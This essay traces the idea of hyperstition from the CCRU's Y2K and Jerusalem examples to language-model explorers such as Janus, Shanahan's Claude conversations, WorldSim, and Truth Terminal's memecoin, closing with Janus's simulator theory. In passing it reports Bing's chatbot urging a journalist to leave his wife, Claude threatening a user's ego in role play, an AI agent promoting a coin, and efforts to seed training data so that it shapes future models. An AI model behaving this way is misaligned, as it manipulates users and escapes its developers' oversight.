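The CCRU's favourite case had a deadline, so it is possible to see how it turned out. The trouble started with a sensible economy. Computer memory was extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits. They assumed that owners would replace the machines long before it mattered, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. (The CCRU blamed the convention on ARPANET, the military forerunner of the internet, but ARPANET dates from 1969.)

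A program that stores years as two digits calculates the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from the current year. In 1999 it computes 99 − 65 and gets 34, but in 2000 it computes 00 − 65 and gets −65. Whether this matters depends on what the program does next, and in the 1990s nobody knew how many programs would cause problems.

The CCRU saw that a purely technical account of the bug left out what happened once people heard about it. It pointed out that an airline could repair all its own computers and still depend on agencies that had not repaired theirs. Each organisation therefore had reason to worry about all the others, and one firm's precautions did not reassure its neighbours. Newton summed this up in *Y2paniK* as "panic is creation". The bug also had an exact date, which is rare in a disaster, so everybody worried about the same midnight.

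Before the date arrived, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that concerns about the bug already seemed to be changing when firms bought inventory and made investments, and how many programmers they wanted. This supports the CCRU's main claim, that the event had large effects before any clock turned over. But Newton probably overstated the cost, which he put at 3.6 trillion dollars "and counting". Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* gives estimates of 300 to 500 billion for the whole world, which would make his figure at least seven times too high. The Commerce Department did not expect the bug to affect total output for long.

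Little went wrong in January 2000. Route Fifty's *Agency IT chiefs exhale as systems sail into 2000* (2000) lists a malfunction in a classified Defense Department satellite system and post offices that printed the wrong date on receipts. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), published at the end of February, described most of the documented American failures as minor, local and brief. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chair, thought embarrassment had kept some of the trouble abroad out of the newspapers.

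People disagreed about why so little went wrong. John Koskinen, who had coordinated the American government's effort, argued in USInfo's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet night proved the repairs had worked. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, said in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that federal agencies had not wasted their eight billion dollars. He considered private companies' heavy spending independent proof of this, because their boards of directors would not have let them squander money. But directors read the same newspapers as everyone else, so if there was a panic, it probably affected them too.

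A better test would compare places that spent a lot with places that spent little. Developing countries had no serious disruptions either, which counts somewhat against Koskinen, although many of them had fewer computers that could fail. Slate found that no government, company or university had gone back to settle the question. The repairs probably prevented some failures, and a good part of the spending was probably unnecessary, but nobody knows how much.

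Either way, the case is awkward for the CCRU. The 1990s story described planes, banks and power stations failing. If the repairs worked, the story helped to prevent what it described, which is the opposite of making itself real. If the danger was always small, the story was just wrong. The CCRU had an answer, because it held that hype and panic are the event already happening, and Newton called the bug the most expensive accident in history "whatever happens". But by that standard, any scare that makes people spend money counts as a success, even if its prediction is completely wrong.

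Another fiction in the material described a new calendar that people could have adopted but didn't. Newton wrote of cults that wanted to leave the Y2K bug unfixed, because the computers' two-digit year count amounted to a calendar with 1900 as year zero.

*What Didn't Happen at the Millennium?* imagines Iris Carver four years on, writing a book about the cults and beginning to feel that the anticlimax is "strangely artificial", as if it were hiding something. The piece is undated, so the group may well have written it before the millennium. It's a good parody of what believers do when a prophecy fails, but it is also uncomfortably close to the "whatever happens" defence.

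### Land's account in 2009

Carstens interviewed Land a decade after the bug, and by then the examples had changed. Land now defined hyperstition as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". In positive feedback, the result of a process strengthens the process, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. One part of Land's circuit is an idea. People hear about cyberspace, some of them invest in it, the investment produces machines, and the machines make the idea more convincing to the next investor.

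A process with positive feedback can die out or keep growing. Suppose each dollar invested in cyberspace produces enough working technology to attract another 50 cents. Total investment is then $1 + $0.50 + $0.25 and so on, which approaches $2 as the process dies out. If each dollar attracts more than a dollar, the total keeps growing until money or people run short. Land's definition covers both cases, but most of what we'd want to know about a particular hyperstition depends on which one applies.

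Land acknowledged part of this gap when he told Carstens that hyperstition turns lies into truths under "favorable" circumstances, which require further investigation. He also called it an experimental science. That would require experiments, or at least a list of failed ideas that people promoted as hard as the successful ones.

His other main case was Jerusalem. Land said the monotheistic religions treated it as a holy city with a special destiny, and so ensured the cultural and political investment that made the claim true. Belief in the city's importance is an obvious reason why it has had far more attention from armies, builders and diplomats than its size or position would explain. Enough believers can give a city a "special destiny" in the sense that it will matter a great deal in history. But the phrase also means that God has chosen Jerusalem, and the number of believers has no bearing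 on whether that is true.

Newton had already used Jerusalem in this way before the millennium, writing about groups that plotted to demolish the Al-Aqsa mosque and the Dome of the Rock so that a new temple could be built and the Messiah would come. These groups treat the prophecy as instructions, and they could conceivably carry out the part about the temple.

### Does the future act on the present?

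Most of what Land told Carstens needs nothing stranger than investors and pilgrims. But Land also said that the seeds of technological progress are "retro-deposited out of the future". Retrocausation, the action of a later event on an earlier one, runs through the CCRU's writing from the start. In its *Prehistory* the group announced a different kind of time with the words "Here, cause does not follow effect". (This is true of ordinary time as well. They seem to have got it the wrong way round, and the version that katasonix posted to Nettime has the same slip.)

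The ordinary reading is that people's expectations about the future affect the present. A manager who hired programmers in 1998 to fix the Y2K bug did so because of what she expected at the time. If an unrelated catastrophe had destroyed every computer just before midnight on the last day of 1999, the bug would never have struck. She would still have hired the programmers in 1998, so her decision did not depend on anything that happened in January 2000.

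Newton called the bug "a disaster that comes from the future", but the disaster never happened, so it cannot have caused anything earlier. The CCRU might reply that it meant potentials, which it regarded, following Deleuze, as real before they become actual. Even if so, the potential for failure already existed in the computers in 1998, so it too acted forwards in time.

Some claims that the future changes the past are about how the past can be described. Avanessian and Hennig use the example of Afrofuturism, a name from the early 1990s for science-fiction themes in Black music and art. Once critics had the name, they could describe records from decades earlier as Afrofuturist, which gave the movement a past without changing how the records sounded. Similarly, nobody in 1618 could have said that the Thirty Years' War was beginning, because nobody knew how long it would last. Later events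 change what we can truly say about earlier ones, and this may be what the CCRU meant by a line Carstens quotes, that once something is real, "in a sense, it's always been".

Avanessian and Hennig sometimes move from this to a much bolder claim. They write that concepts of time produce more time, since geology has given us immensely more of it than the 6,000 years in the Bible. But geologists only discovered those years, and the past would have been just as long if nobody had studied it.

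On the strong reading, the future itself acts. For that to be true, the later event would have to exist in some sense that lets it act, so the future could not still be open. Many philosophers accept a fixed future, but they don't usually think it affects the past. The later event's influence would also need a route to the earlier one. And the earlier event would have to vary with the later one even when everything before the earlier event stayed the same, but the programmers' invoices don't vary in this way.

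The CCRU knew of one possible route, closed time-like curves, which a footnote in *Lemurian Time War* mentions. These are paths through space and time that lead back to their starting point. The equations of general relativity allow them in some hypothetical universes, but nobody has observed one. Such a curve would also have to carry a signal to a particular writer, and no one has suggested how.

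Backward causation also raises a logical problem. If an event in 2000 caused something in 1998, then someone who noticed the effect in 1998 could try to prevent the cause. The usual way to avoid this contradiction is to say that events on a closed loop are always consistent, so every attempt at prevention fails. The same footnote includes the awkward conclusion that time would then need no law to protect it, which would leave Kaye's employers, the essay's villains, with nothing to do. The CCRU responds that the problem of enforcement is "far more intricate", which works as a joke in a story about a bureaucracy but does little to answer the objection.

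*Lemurian Time War* does at least show what good evidence would look like. Kaye describes a manuscript, catalogued in Vysparov's library since 1789, that contains a story Burroughs published in 1987. If someone produced the manuscript and tests of its paper and ink confirmed its age, neither chance nor influence would explain the match. Gibson's novels are much weaker evidence, because they match the later internet only loosely and some of the people who built it had read them.

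So the ordinary reading accounts for every real case that Land and the CCRU offered. It is harder to tell how far they meant the other reading, because a writer who professes unbelief can always decline to defend a claim. In the essay "Circuitries", Land asked how it would feel to be "smuggled back out of the future" in order to undermine the conditions that led to that future. This wording matters because someone who says "I want this to happen" can expect an argument, while someone who claims to come from a future where it has already happened is presenting it as settled.

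### The loop without the Old Ones

In 2013 Alex Williams described hyperstitions as narratives that bring about their own reality through feedback loops and create new political "attractors", meaning conditions that a society tends to settle into. In a 2017 essay in Cyclops Journal, O'Sullivan compared this description with the four phrases of the CCRU's definition. O'Sullivan found that the left accelerationists had kept the fiction that makes itself real and the loop from an imagined future to the present, but had left out the call to the Old Ones and the idea of a mythos.

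Williams and Srnicek mentioned mythical figures, including Loki, Prometheus and Coyote, in an essay on automated trading. O'Sullivan doesn't count these as hyperstition, because they used the tricksters to illustrate an argument, whereas in a proper mythos Coyote would have made the argument.

O'Sullivan suggests several reasons for the omission. The left accelerationists wanted a rational programme, and monsters didn't fit in one. Myth has also tended to serve the reactionary right. In Land's writing, the power that calls from the future is capitalism itself, free of human control, so a left-wing writer who kept the Old Ones would be supporting the system they oppose.

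Williams's version explains how fictions come true just as well as the original, since cyberspace, Jerusalem and the panic over the millennium bug all make sense without Lovecraft. O'Sullivan worried instead that Land's myths were attracting a new generation of readers, some of whom might have ignored the same views in plain prose. He thought the left needed myths of its own, which he called "myth-science", a term borrowed from the jazz musician Sun Ra. A feedback loop needs people who want to repeat the story, and few would repeat a phrase like "new sociopolitical attractors".

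## How did language model explorers take up the word?

Language model explorers had the idea of hyperstition before they had the word. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they were playing with writing that becomes real, but their earliest firmly dated uses of "hyperstition" come from March and April 2024. In November 2024, Shanahan and Singler described communities whose members often appealed to the concept, so somebody must have been using the word before March. Those earlier uses are hard to find because explorers do much of their talking on X and in Discord chat rooms, where old messages are hard to search and easy to delete.

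### Janus and GPT-3

Janus started using GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, when an old school friend recommended it. Until then, Janus had studied optics as an amateur, mostly the interference patterns of light waves. Janus first used the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it, and later through OpenAI's API. Hundreds of hours with the model led to Loom and the essays that made Janus known.

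The Cyborgism Wiki, which Janus helped to build, has an undated entry called *Janus*. According to the entry, Janus first appeared in 2020 on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. The entry describes Janus as a pseudonymous alignment researcher and also as "a made-up character" who affects the real world by "translating mythological artifacts like Loom into reality". This closely resembles the CCRU's idea of a carrier, although the entry doesn't use the CCRU's terms. Janus is a less elusive carrier than Professor Barker, because a real person does the work and answers questions about it.

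The entry also corrects the mistaken beliefs that Janus created the "shoggoth" meme, which pictures a language model as a Lovecraftian monster, and named the Waluigi effect, the idea that a model trained to play a good character can easily flip into the opposite. People tend to credit the best-known name, as they did with Land. The claim that Janus brought "hyperstition" to AI therefore needs a dated text as evidence.

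Like Janus, other writers treated GPT-3 as something uncanny, and the mystical tone dates from the model's first year. Burning Shore's *What kind of new language could the insect teach us?* describes *Pharmako-AI*, a 2020 book credited solely to K Allado-McDowell, although GPT-3 generated most of its pages. The review addresses its readers as wizards and "ontological midwives".

Janus's own experiments often produced stories about texts that come alive. Astral Codex Ten reprinted a passage in which GPT-3 continues a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. In it, a professor describes a kind of magic book that holds a collection of possible stories, with spirits in it who are aware of themselves only on its pages. The description fits GPT-3 fairly well, which is less surprising given that Janus chose which of the model's continuations to keep.

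Janus took this further in *language ex machina*, an essay written mostly by code-davinci-002, another OpenAI base model. Janus supplied a single heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", then used Loom to choose among continuations and made a few small edits. The essay raises the question of whether its own words can "step themselves into being". It also contains links that lead nowhere and a quotation falsely attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman.

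Janus said that generating this partly fictional essay helped to form ideas that went into *Simulators*, the 2022 essay that described language models as simulators. But Janus had been steering the text towards ideas already partly formed, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. Janus credits the model with one new idea, which compares the random choice of each word to a measurement in quantum physics. The idea is that each choice adds detail to the text that nothing earlier had determined.

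### Prophecies

The best evidence that Janus had read writers in the CCRU's circle is *Prophecies*, a long series of quotations about language and machines on Janus's website, generative.ink. The page opens with the warning "some quotes are apocryphal". The first quotation, spoken by the god Janus, comes from the Roman poet Ovid in 8 AD, and the last are dated 2026. Most of the early ones are genuine, including the mathematician I. J. Good's 1963 prediction that the first ultraintelligent machine would have to be very good at ordinary language.

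As the dates approach the future, the quotations become fictional. Base models wrote the fictional ones, and Janus used Loom to choose the best, often leaving them attributed to real people. One entry for 2025 is a "Final Blog Entry?" by Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who died in 2002.

Some readers have had trouble telling the two kinds apart. In an academic paper, Shanahan and Singler quote an entry about AI artworks so intricate that they seem to have fallen from another world. The page credits the entry to a story by the science fiction author Martin L. Shoemaker. Shanahan and Singler could not find the story anywhere else online, and they leave open whether it exists. It almost certainly doesn't, because the entry is dated 2026 and appears deep in the part of the page that models wrote.

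Nick Land has an entry for 1993, taken from the essay "Machinic Desire". Land writes that AI is "already lurking" in the future and pulls humanity towards it, and that it will not arrive as the product of an engineering project. There is also a long extract from a 2018 book by Reza Negarestani, who wrote some of the first posts on the Hyperstition blog in 2004. So Janus and the CCRU shared some reading, but neither extract contains the word "hyperstition", and Janus could have quoted Land without having picked up the word.

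Several of the invented entries come very close to the concept, including these two, neither of which uses the word. In one, under the name of the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser, everything people or AIs write has become training data for the next AI. Everybody knows this, so they begin to act with that AI in mind, and the world turns into a party game. Another, under the name of the essayist Gwern Branwen, describes prophecies as "patterns of hope that cause the universe to respond to their vividness".

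These entries have done badly as forecasts. In a passage dated 13 August in the 2026 section, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and IBM all suddenly vanish, and their web addresses lead to pages that read "Hold Still". The companies still exist, but this isn't much of a test of hyperstition, since nobody was trying to make the prophecy come true.

Some later additions are more practical. In an entry for 2022, John David Pressman, another explorer, predicts that the works that survive this period will become part of the background from which all future media are made. In an entry for 2023, he writes directly to future language models, explains why some people hate them, and advises them not to "resent or threaten your detractors". The text discusses ChatGPT and the troubled launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, so GPT-3 can't have made it up in 2020. By 2023, then, someone close to Janus was writing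 for models to read, which is an attempt at hyperstition in the training sense, though Pressman doesn't call it that.

Another text from that spring suggests that "hyperstition" was not yet the obvious word to use. In Burning Shore's *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (2023), Erik Davis, who has written about technology and the occult for decades, discussed golems, sorcerers' apprentices and Lovecraftian monsters in connection with chatbots. Davis warned that people who try to expose a chatbot's hidden desires are likely to get caught in "our own self-fulfilling narratives". "Hyperstition" would have fitted this warning well, but Davis organised the essay around the word "weird" instead.

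### Shanahan's conversations with Claude

The earliest dated use was in a conversation between Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, and Claude 3 Opus on 6 and 7 March 2024, within days of the model's release. The conversation ran to 43,000 words over 49 turns. It began with consciousness and moved on to selfhood, suffering and Buddhism, and Shanahan brought up hyperstition in the last third.

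Claude already knew the word. In a reply of more than 1,100 words, it credited the CCRU and gave chaos magic, Lovecraft and the Singularity (a predicted point at which AI improves beyond human understanding) as examples. It then applied the idea to itself, asking what it would mean to see through its own "hyperstitional conditioning" if human stories about AI had helped to bring it about. It suggested that Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", and Vernor Vinge's writing on the Singularity were self-fulfilling prophecies that had helped to shape technology.

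Shanahan encouraged Claude to go on: "Dream yourself into existence and manifest the form you ultimately want to take." Claude described several forms, including a "cybernetic shaman", a godlike overmind and a digital bodhisattva (in Buddhism, someone who works for the enlightenment of others) who would guide humanity into a new phase of consciousness.

A second conversation on 20 March, in which Claude played Maitreya, was more ecstatic and ran to 14,000 words over 38 turns. Shanahan asked about the CCRU by name because its ideas already seemed to be appearing in Claude's answers. Claude praised the group's "wild and brilliant minds".

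Shanahan and Singler then read the transcripts much as an anthropologist reads interviews, asking where Claude's images came from rather than whether its claims were true. In the second conversation they found material from Hinduism, Gnosticism, Theosophy, paganism, *Alice in Wonderland*, *The Matrix* and many other sources, but no terms specific to Islam. Claude also recited a Buddhist mantra and a line from the occultist Aleister Crowley, and got both slightly wrong. The mixture was familiar to Beth Singler, who had done fieldwork among New Age believers. They concluded that much of what seems original in Claude's answers had been circulating among people for decades.

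Their caution about originality applies to hyperstition too. Claude's reply is good evidence that its training corpus included texts about the CCRU, which by 2024 had a book, a large website and years of commentary, but poor evidence about what Claude is or wants. Even the digital bodhisattva may have a human source. Shanahan published a paper with a similar vision in 2012, and according to the article, Claude's training data may well have included it. If so, Shanahan had prompted the model to produce a version of his own idea.

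### WorldSim and Hyperstition Night

The word reached a larger audience that spring through WorldSim, which was invented by Karan Malhotra, a founder of Nous Research. The company develops openly available language models. Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024), a podcast episode from that April, includes a recording of Malhotra demonstrating WorldSim.

In WorldSim, Claude 3 acts as a computer that takes typed commands. When the user asks to see a folder, the model makes up files that might be in it. In the demonstration, one of these was a program called worldsim.exe. Malhotra recalled feeling an urgent need to run it on first seeing it. The model responded with a welcome to a world simulator and a list of commands for making universes. Malhotra created one and asked for Twitter to be in it, but didn't specify when Twitter should start. It therefore began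 at the same moment as the universe and went unused for 4.5 billion years, until humans evolved, posted the first tweet and immediately began arguing.

Malhotra read out the text that puts the model in this mood, and it includes the phrase "hyperstition is necessary". Malhotra didn't explain the concept, and described this part of the text as "just a poetic phrasing" to help the model loosen up. So in one of the first dated uses by an explorer, "hyperstition" serves to make a certain kind of output more likely, not to state a theory.

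The exact date of the phrase is uncertain. Latent Space dates WorldSim to the end of March, but Shanahan's conversation of 20 March already drew on a version of the text that Malhotra had posted on X. WorldSim may only have become widely available at the end of the month. Either way, Shanahan's first conversation came before the podcast, and there is no sign that one use led to the other. The two speakers seem more likely to have drawn on the same talk.

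WorldSim is a better example of hyperstition than the line in its prompt. Malhotra became interested in a program that existed only in a model's output, and shared the text that produced it. Other people tried it, and Nous Research gave it a website, turning the imaginary program into a real service with the same name. Malhotra's text had already told the model that the user was talking to "the simulator", so the model didn't invent the program from nothing. But the fiction helped to bring about the thing it described because people acted on it, as Land's definition requires.

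WorldSim soon had an offspring. Rob Haisfield and a co-founder, whom Haisfield had met through Malhotra, built WebSim in a day at a hackathon, an event where programmers make something quickly. A WebSim user types any web address, real or invented, and Claude writes the page that might be there. The links on that page lead to more pages that don't exist until someone clicks on them. One user asked for a version of Figma, a well-known design program. At first it couldn't do anything, so another user kept asking for improvements until it could draw shapes and save the picture as a file. Janus was an enthusiast too, and managed to put Internet Explorer inside Internet Explorer inside Windows 98. (The podcast's automatic transcript calls Janus "Janice aka Replicate", which should worry anyone who hopes to trace a rare word through machine-made transcripts.)

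In April, Haisfield presented WebSim at Hyperstition Night (also called Hyperstition Hack Night), an event at AGI House, a venue for AI gatherings in San Francisco. He invited the guests to make their own pages and rework each other's. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who often speaks about consciousness, also gave a talk.

Latent Space never explains the name of the event. Judging by what people did there, "hyperstition" had come to mean something like describing a thing that doesn't exist and having the computer produce it. This differs considerably from the CCRU's meaning. In Land's account, cyberspace had to circulate for years and convince investors, whereas the imaginary Figma needed only a series of clear requests to a model that could write code. Still, the event shows that by April 2024 the word was familiar enough in San Francisco to put on an invitation.

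### What Janus said, and what others said about Janus

That month Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop development of the most advanced AI, asked on X what Janus was doing with Claude. Shanahan and Singler reprint much of the discussion. Janus replied that Claude's abilities didn't fit our existing categories, and wrote of ideas overflowing all existing stories "to make reality bloom into a dream". This will remind many readers of the CCRU, though the word "hyperstition" doesn't appear.

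Shanahan then offered a plainer account, in which Janus and others were studying the stranger behaviour of a mind-like artefact and using what they found to test concepts such as selfhood and consciousness. They were also making performance art and having "weird and interesting fun", usually all at once. Janus answered that Shanahan was "correct on all counts".

As the article notes, this account doesn't include any plan to shape future models by filling the web with a certain kind of text. The omission matters because the same article suggests, as one possible interpretation, that Janus has a "hyperstitional view of reality", in which people can rewrite the world through new stories. This interpretation may be right, and Janus's wiki entry supports it. But other people proposed it later, and the description of the work that Janus endorsed in April 2024 doesn't mention such a view.

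The word's route from the CCRU to the explorers is also an inference. Land's books and essays are the most obvious source, given the extract in *Prophecies*. Online accelerationism is another possible source. Nous Research calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company", and Shanahan and Singler take this as a sign of a link to accelerationism, though "accelerator" is also an ordinary word for a scheme that helps start-ups.

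A third possibility is "meme magic". During the 2016 American election, some of Donald Trump's supporters on message boards connected Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character, with an ancient Egyptian god called Kek. They talked, with varying amounts of irony, about using memes to get Trump elected. Egil Asprem, a scholar of esotericism whom Shanahan and Singler cite, thought their actual tactics were ordinary information warfare. People who spent time online in those years could have got the idea from meme magic that jokes might change reality, and could have come across the word "hyperstition" in discussions of it.

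Different explorers may have taken different routes, or more than one. The surviving evidence supports a similarity in ideas and some shared books. Settling the matter would require a post in which an early user says where the word came from.

### The Goatse of Gnosis

The explorers' most famous case came from a project by Andy Ayrey. In 2024 Ayrey set pairs of Claude 3 Opus instances talking to each other and published the conversations as the Infinite Backrooms, named after an internet horror story about endless empty rooms. Each instance's reply became the other's prompt, with no human taking a turn, and many of the conversations drifted into the same sort of cosmic prophecy as Shanahan's second conversation.

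Some of this text concerned "the Great Goatse of Gnosis". Gnosis is secret spiritual knowledge, and Goatse is a pornographic picture that people have tricked each other into opening since the early days of the web. Ayrey used material from the conversations to train Terminal of Truths, also known as Truth Terminal, the agent that later announced Goatseus Maximus on X. The agent's name resembles another phrase in Malhotra's WorldSim text, about a terminal that lets "the truths speak through". Ayrey may have borrowed it from there, but the similar wording is the only evidence.

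In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the Terminal of Truths project $50,000 in bitcoin, which brought the agent a good deal of attention from people interested in cryptocurrency. In October the Goatseus Maximus coin appeared on pump.fun, a website where anyone can make a new coin, and the agent soon endorsed it.

The figure of over 500 million dollars is the coin's market value, which is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins. If there are a billion coins and the last buyer paid 50 cents for one, the market value is 500 million dollars, even if buyers have put in far less. The owners could not all sell at 50 cents, because the price would collapse as they tried.

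The AI's text supplied the coin's name and joke, and nobody would have created this particular coin without that text. It also supplied much of what buyers were paying for. Shanahan and Singler explain that a memecoin's price depends largely on hype and on the "lore" behind it, and the story of a computer prophet was unusually good lore. The AI's endorsement also helped, because it let traders say that the AI had chosen the coin.

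The rest depended on people's choices. Ayrey decided to set up the conversations, train a model on them and give it a public account. Somebody made the coin, and traders already looking for the next one bought it. If they hadn't, the prophecy would have remained a series of odd posts. Much of the same money would probably have gone into some other coin if the posts had never appeared, so the text seems to have had a large effect on which coin rose but a much smaller one on whether traders would gamble on memecoins at all.

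Goatseus Maximus is also a selected example, since we hear about it because it succeeded. Most coins on sites like pump.fun come to nothing, and many of them have a story attached. To learn how much a strange AI prophecy adds to a coin's chances, someone would have to count the prophecies whose coins failed as well.

Ayrey called the affair a study in "memetic contagion and the tail risks of unsupervised infinite idea generation". "Infinite" is reasonable, since the models could continue for as long as someone paid for the computing. "Unsupervised" fits the conversations better than what followed, because several people passed the idea along before it reached the market, and any of them could have stopped it.

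### Why the word appealed, and the charge of role play

Shared reading explains some of the appeal, and style explains more. Many explorers love base models and find the polite assistants that companies make from them dull. Nous Research's undated essay *The Instruct Monomyth* defends base models and calls training a model to follow instructions "active exile from infinity". It reads as if a base model had helped to write it. People who enjoy prose like this were likely to enjoy the CCRU's writing, which was similarly dense and also tended to obscure who wrote it. The word "hyperstition" also suited them because it suggested magic, hype and computers at once.

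But the explorers also had a better reason to take up the word. The training loop gave the old idea a mechanism, and a more literal example than any the CCRU had. The fictions Land described could become real only through their influence on people such as investors, pilgrims or frightened managers. An explorer who posts a conversation with Claude adds directly, in a very small way, to the material from which some future Claude may take its ideas about itself.

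Shanahan and Singler think that this offers an "alluring route" to well-behaved AI, and they treat their own transcripts as early evidence that models tend towards benevolent roles. Two conversations are weak evidence for that. Anthropic had trained Claude to be kind before Shanahan spoke to it, and Shanahan had brought up Buddhism, which has many benevolent characters. In the second conversation, Claude threatened to devour the user's ego when asked to play a goddess.

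They also noticed that a number of active explorers publish sinister AI text, which conflicts with the hopeful version's aim of filling the training data with gentle machines. They offer a possible justification, that a corpus of only nice characters might produce a less capable model, or one that flips into the opposite, as in the Waluigi effect. They trace this idea back through Jung and Nietzsche to Heraclitus, but that history isn't experimental support. A simpler explanation is that frightening posts get more attention. Roko Mijic, after whom Roko's basilisk is named, accused Janus of "engagement farming" in the thread that Elmore started.

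Elmore complained instead that the replies to her question were full of "mystery cult horror LARPing" (live-action role-playing), and she thought Janus seemed to endorse the obfuscation. (She later said she had come to like Janus a lot.) On this view, "hyperstition" is a grand name for a game of pretend in which the human hints at a dark prophecy, the model writes one, and the human presents it as a supernatural message.

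Burning Shore gives the best-known example. In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose asked Bing's chatbot about its "shadow self", and it eventually declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Ezra Klein, another journalist, explained that the system had been trained on countless stories about sinister AI and had given Roose the kind he seemed to want.

Shanahan's transcripts fit this explanation well. In both conversations, only the human introduced imaginary objects. Claude sipped its tea because Shanahan had suggested that they stop for a cup. Models can introduce new elements themselves, and Shanahan and Singler mention a case in which GPT-4 added a character to a story. But the human brought up hyperstition first in both conversations. The objection seems right as an account of what happens within a conversation, and the word "hyperstition" adds very little to that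 account.

The argument under *language ex machina* shows the limits of the objection. One reader dismissed the essay as "Curated babble is still babble". Janus replied that several people had called it one of the most profound things they had ever read, and that nonsense couldn't have such an effect on intelligent people. A critic reasonably answered that intelligent people have believed plenty of crazy things. The same critic objected to the false quotation and the dead links, and complained that these falsehoods were now "out there, poisoning the web". That last complaint partly supports Janus's side, because if role play can poison the web, it has effects after the role play ends, whether or not it means anything.

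Late in the role-play in Shanahan's second conversation, for example, Claude became reluctant to act out losing its sanity and worried about the people it would talk to afterwards. Shanahan told it that this instance of Claude would cease to exist when the conversation ended, and that there were "no downstream consequences of this conversation". That was true of Claude's other conversations at the time, but Shanahan then put the full transcript on a public website, where any company collecting text for its next model could find it.

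## How is hyperstition connected with the view of language models as simulators?

If a company does collect Shanahan's transcript, it will train its next model only to predict the words in it. It isn't obvious why that should make a later Claude resemble the Claude in the transcript. The best-known explanation comes from *Simulators*, an essay that Janus published in September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

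### The simulator and its simulacra

Janus began with the training objective. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence the next word is "loyal" 70% of the time and "treacherous" 30% of the time. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A more confident model that assigns them 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average penalty, 0.76, because its penalty is large whenever "treacherous" is the next word. The model whose probabilities match the real frequencies has the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

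The training objective rewards realism, which can be very different from truth. A model that predicts the posts of Twitter celebrities well has to predict many false ones. Janus mentioned a user who got GPT-3 to answer correctly by telling it to simulate a super-smart version of itself. Without such a hint, the most likely continuation of a question may be a mediocre answer, because the web contains many of them.

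The next step is to run the predictor in a loop, adding each sampled token to the text. Janus wrote in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a collection of Janus's forum comments, that "Predictors are (with a sampling loop) simulators!" In the essay, Janus compared a trained model, which determines what can follow from the text so far, to the laws of physics, which determine what can follow from the present state of the world. Janus called the model the simulator. A simulacrum is anything the text depicts, such as a character, a chat room full of people or a computer listing its files.

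A language model can be compared to the fixed rule that turns cells on and off in the Game of Life. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, but the rule doesn't. Similarly, a student's failure on a physics exam doesn't reveal a flaw in the laws of physics. Janus thought that people judged GPT-3 by a single simulacrum whenever they tried one prompt, got a bad answer and announced that the model couldn't do the task.

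Earlier writing about the dangers of AI had mostly imagined an agent, a system that acts to achieve a goal. In such an agent, the trained system is itself the thing that has the goal. A base model is distinct from the characters it simulates, and the goals belong to the characters. The same weights can produce a villain and a detective in one scene, and then ruin the villain's plan because that is how such stories usually go. Janus argued that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power, and called this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

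Janus saw no reason to expect GPT to behave like an agent whose goal is to predict well. Such an agent would try to make text easier to predict and would resist being switched off. GPT never acts during training. The training program shows it finished text and scores its predictions, so those predictions can't change what comes next. Adam Jermyn, another alignment researcher, inferred in an exchange with Janus that a model might still turn out to make self-fulfilling prophecies, but that training doesn't select for them.

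A model that steered the world to make its own predictions come true would be a different problem from hyperstition in the training sense, which needs only text and a model that learns from it. The argument also applies only to base models, because much post-training scores text the model has produced, and this can reward the model for what its output achieves.

### Branching stories

Before Janus described language models as simulators, Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described models like GPT-3 as multiverse generators, because one opening can lead to a tree of stories. If a story has ten turning points with three plausible continuations at each, the tree has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different endings. A blog post by Janus compared this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch. According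 to *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a forum post that recommends the blog post, the analogy partly inspired Loom.

Reynolds and McDonell separated two kinds of uncertainty a reader has in the middle of a story. The reader doesn't know what will happen next, and may also not know things that are already settled in the story's world but that the text hasn't revealed, such as whether the hero's mentor is good or evil. An AI character at the start of a chat is much like the mentor, since a few polite replies fit both a loyal machine and one waiting for its chance.

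A critic on LessWrong suspected that the word "multiverse" impresses people mainly because they read so much into text. Chess programs also consider huge numbers of branches, and nobody calls them multiverse generators. That's a fair point about branching, but both chess players can see the whole board, so chess has no hidden facts like those about the mentor. Hidden facts about characters are what connect this picture with hyperstition.

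### Who joined the two ideas?

*Simulators* doesn't use the word "hyperstition" or mention Land or the CCRU. Its nearest link to what they read is a line from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who wrote *Simulacra and Simulation*, a title close to Janus's terms. The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" appears twice, once where Janus quotes the researcher Alex Flint's warning that people who can only imagine AI as an agent will end up building only agents, and once in a closing list of open questions, which includes whether powerful models will predict self-fulfilling prophecies. Flint's warning is close to hyperstition in the investment sense.

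Janus comes closer in the summary, writing that the post was meant to capture its concepts in words "so GPT can reference them". So in 2022 Janus was already writing partly for future models, as Pressman did more openly the next year.

In the spring of 2024, Malhotra's WorldSim text and the Latent Space episode on "Simulative AI" both used the vocabularies of hyperstition and simulators, but neither explained how the two ideas were connected.

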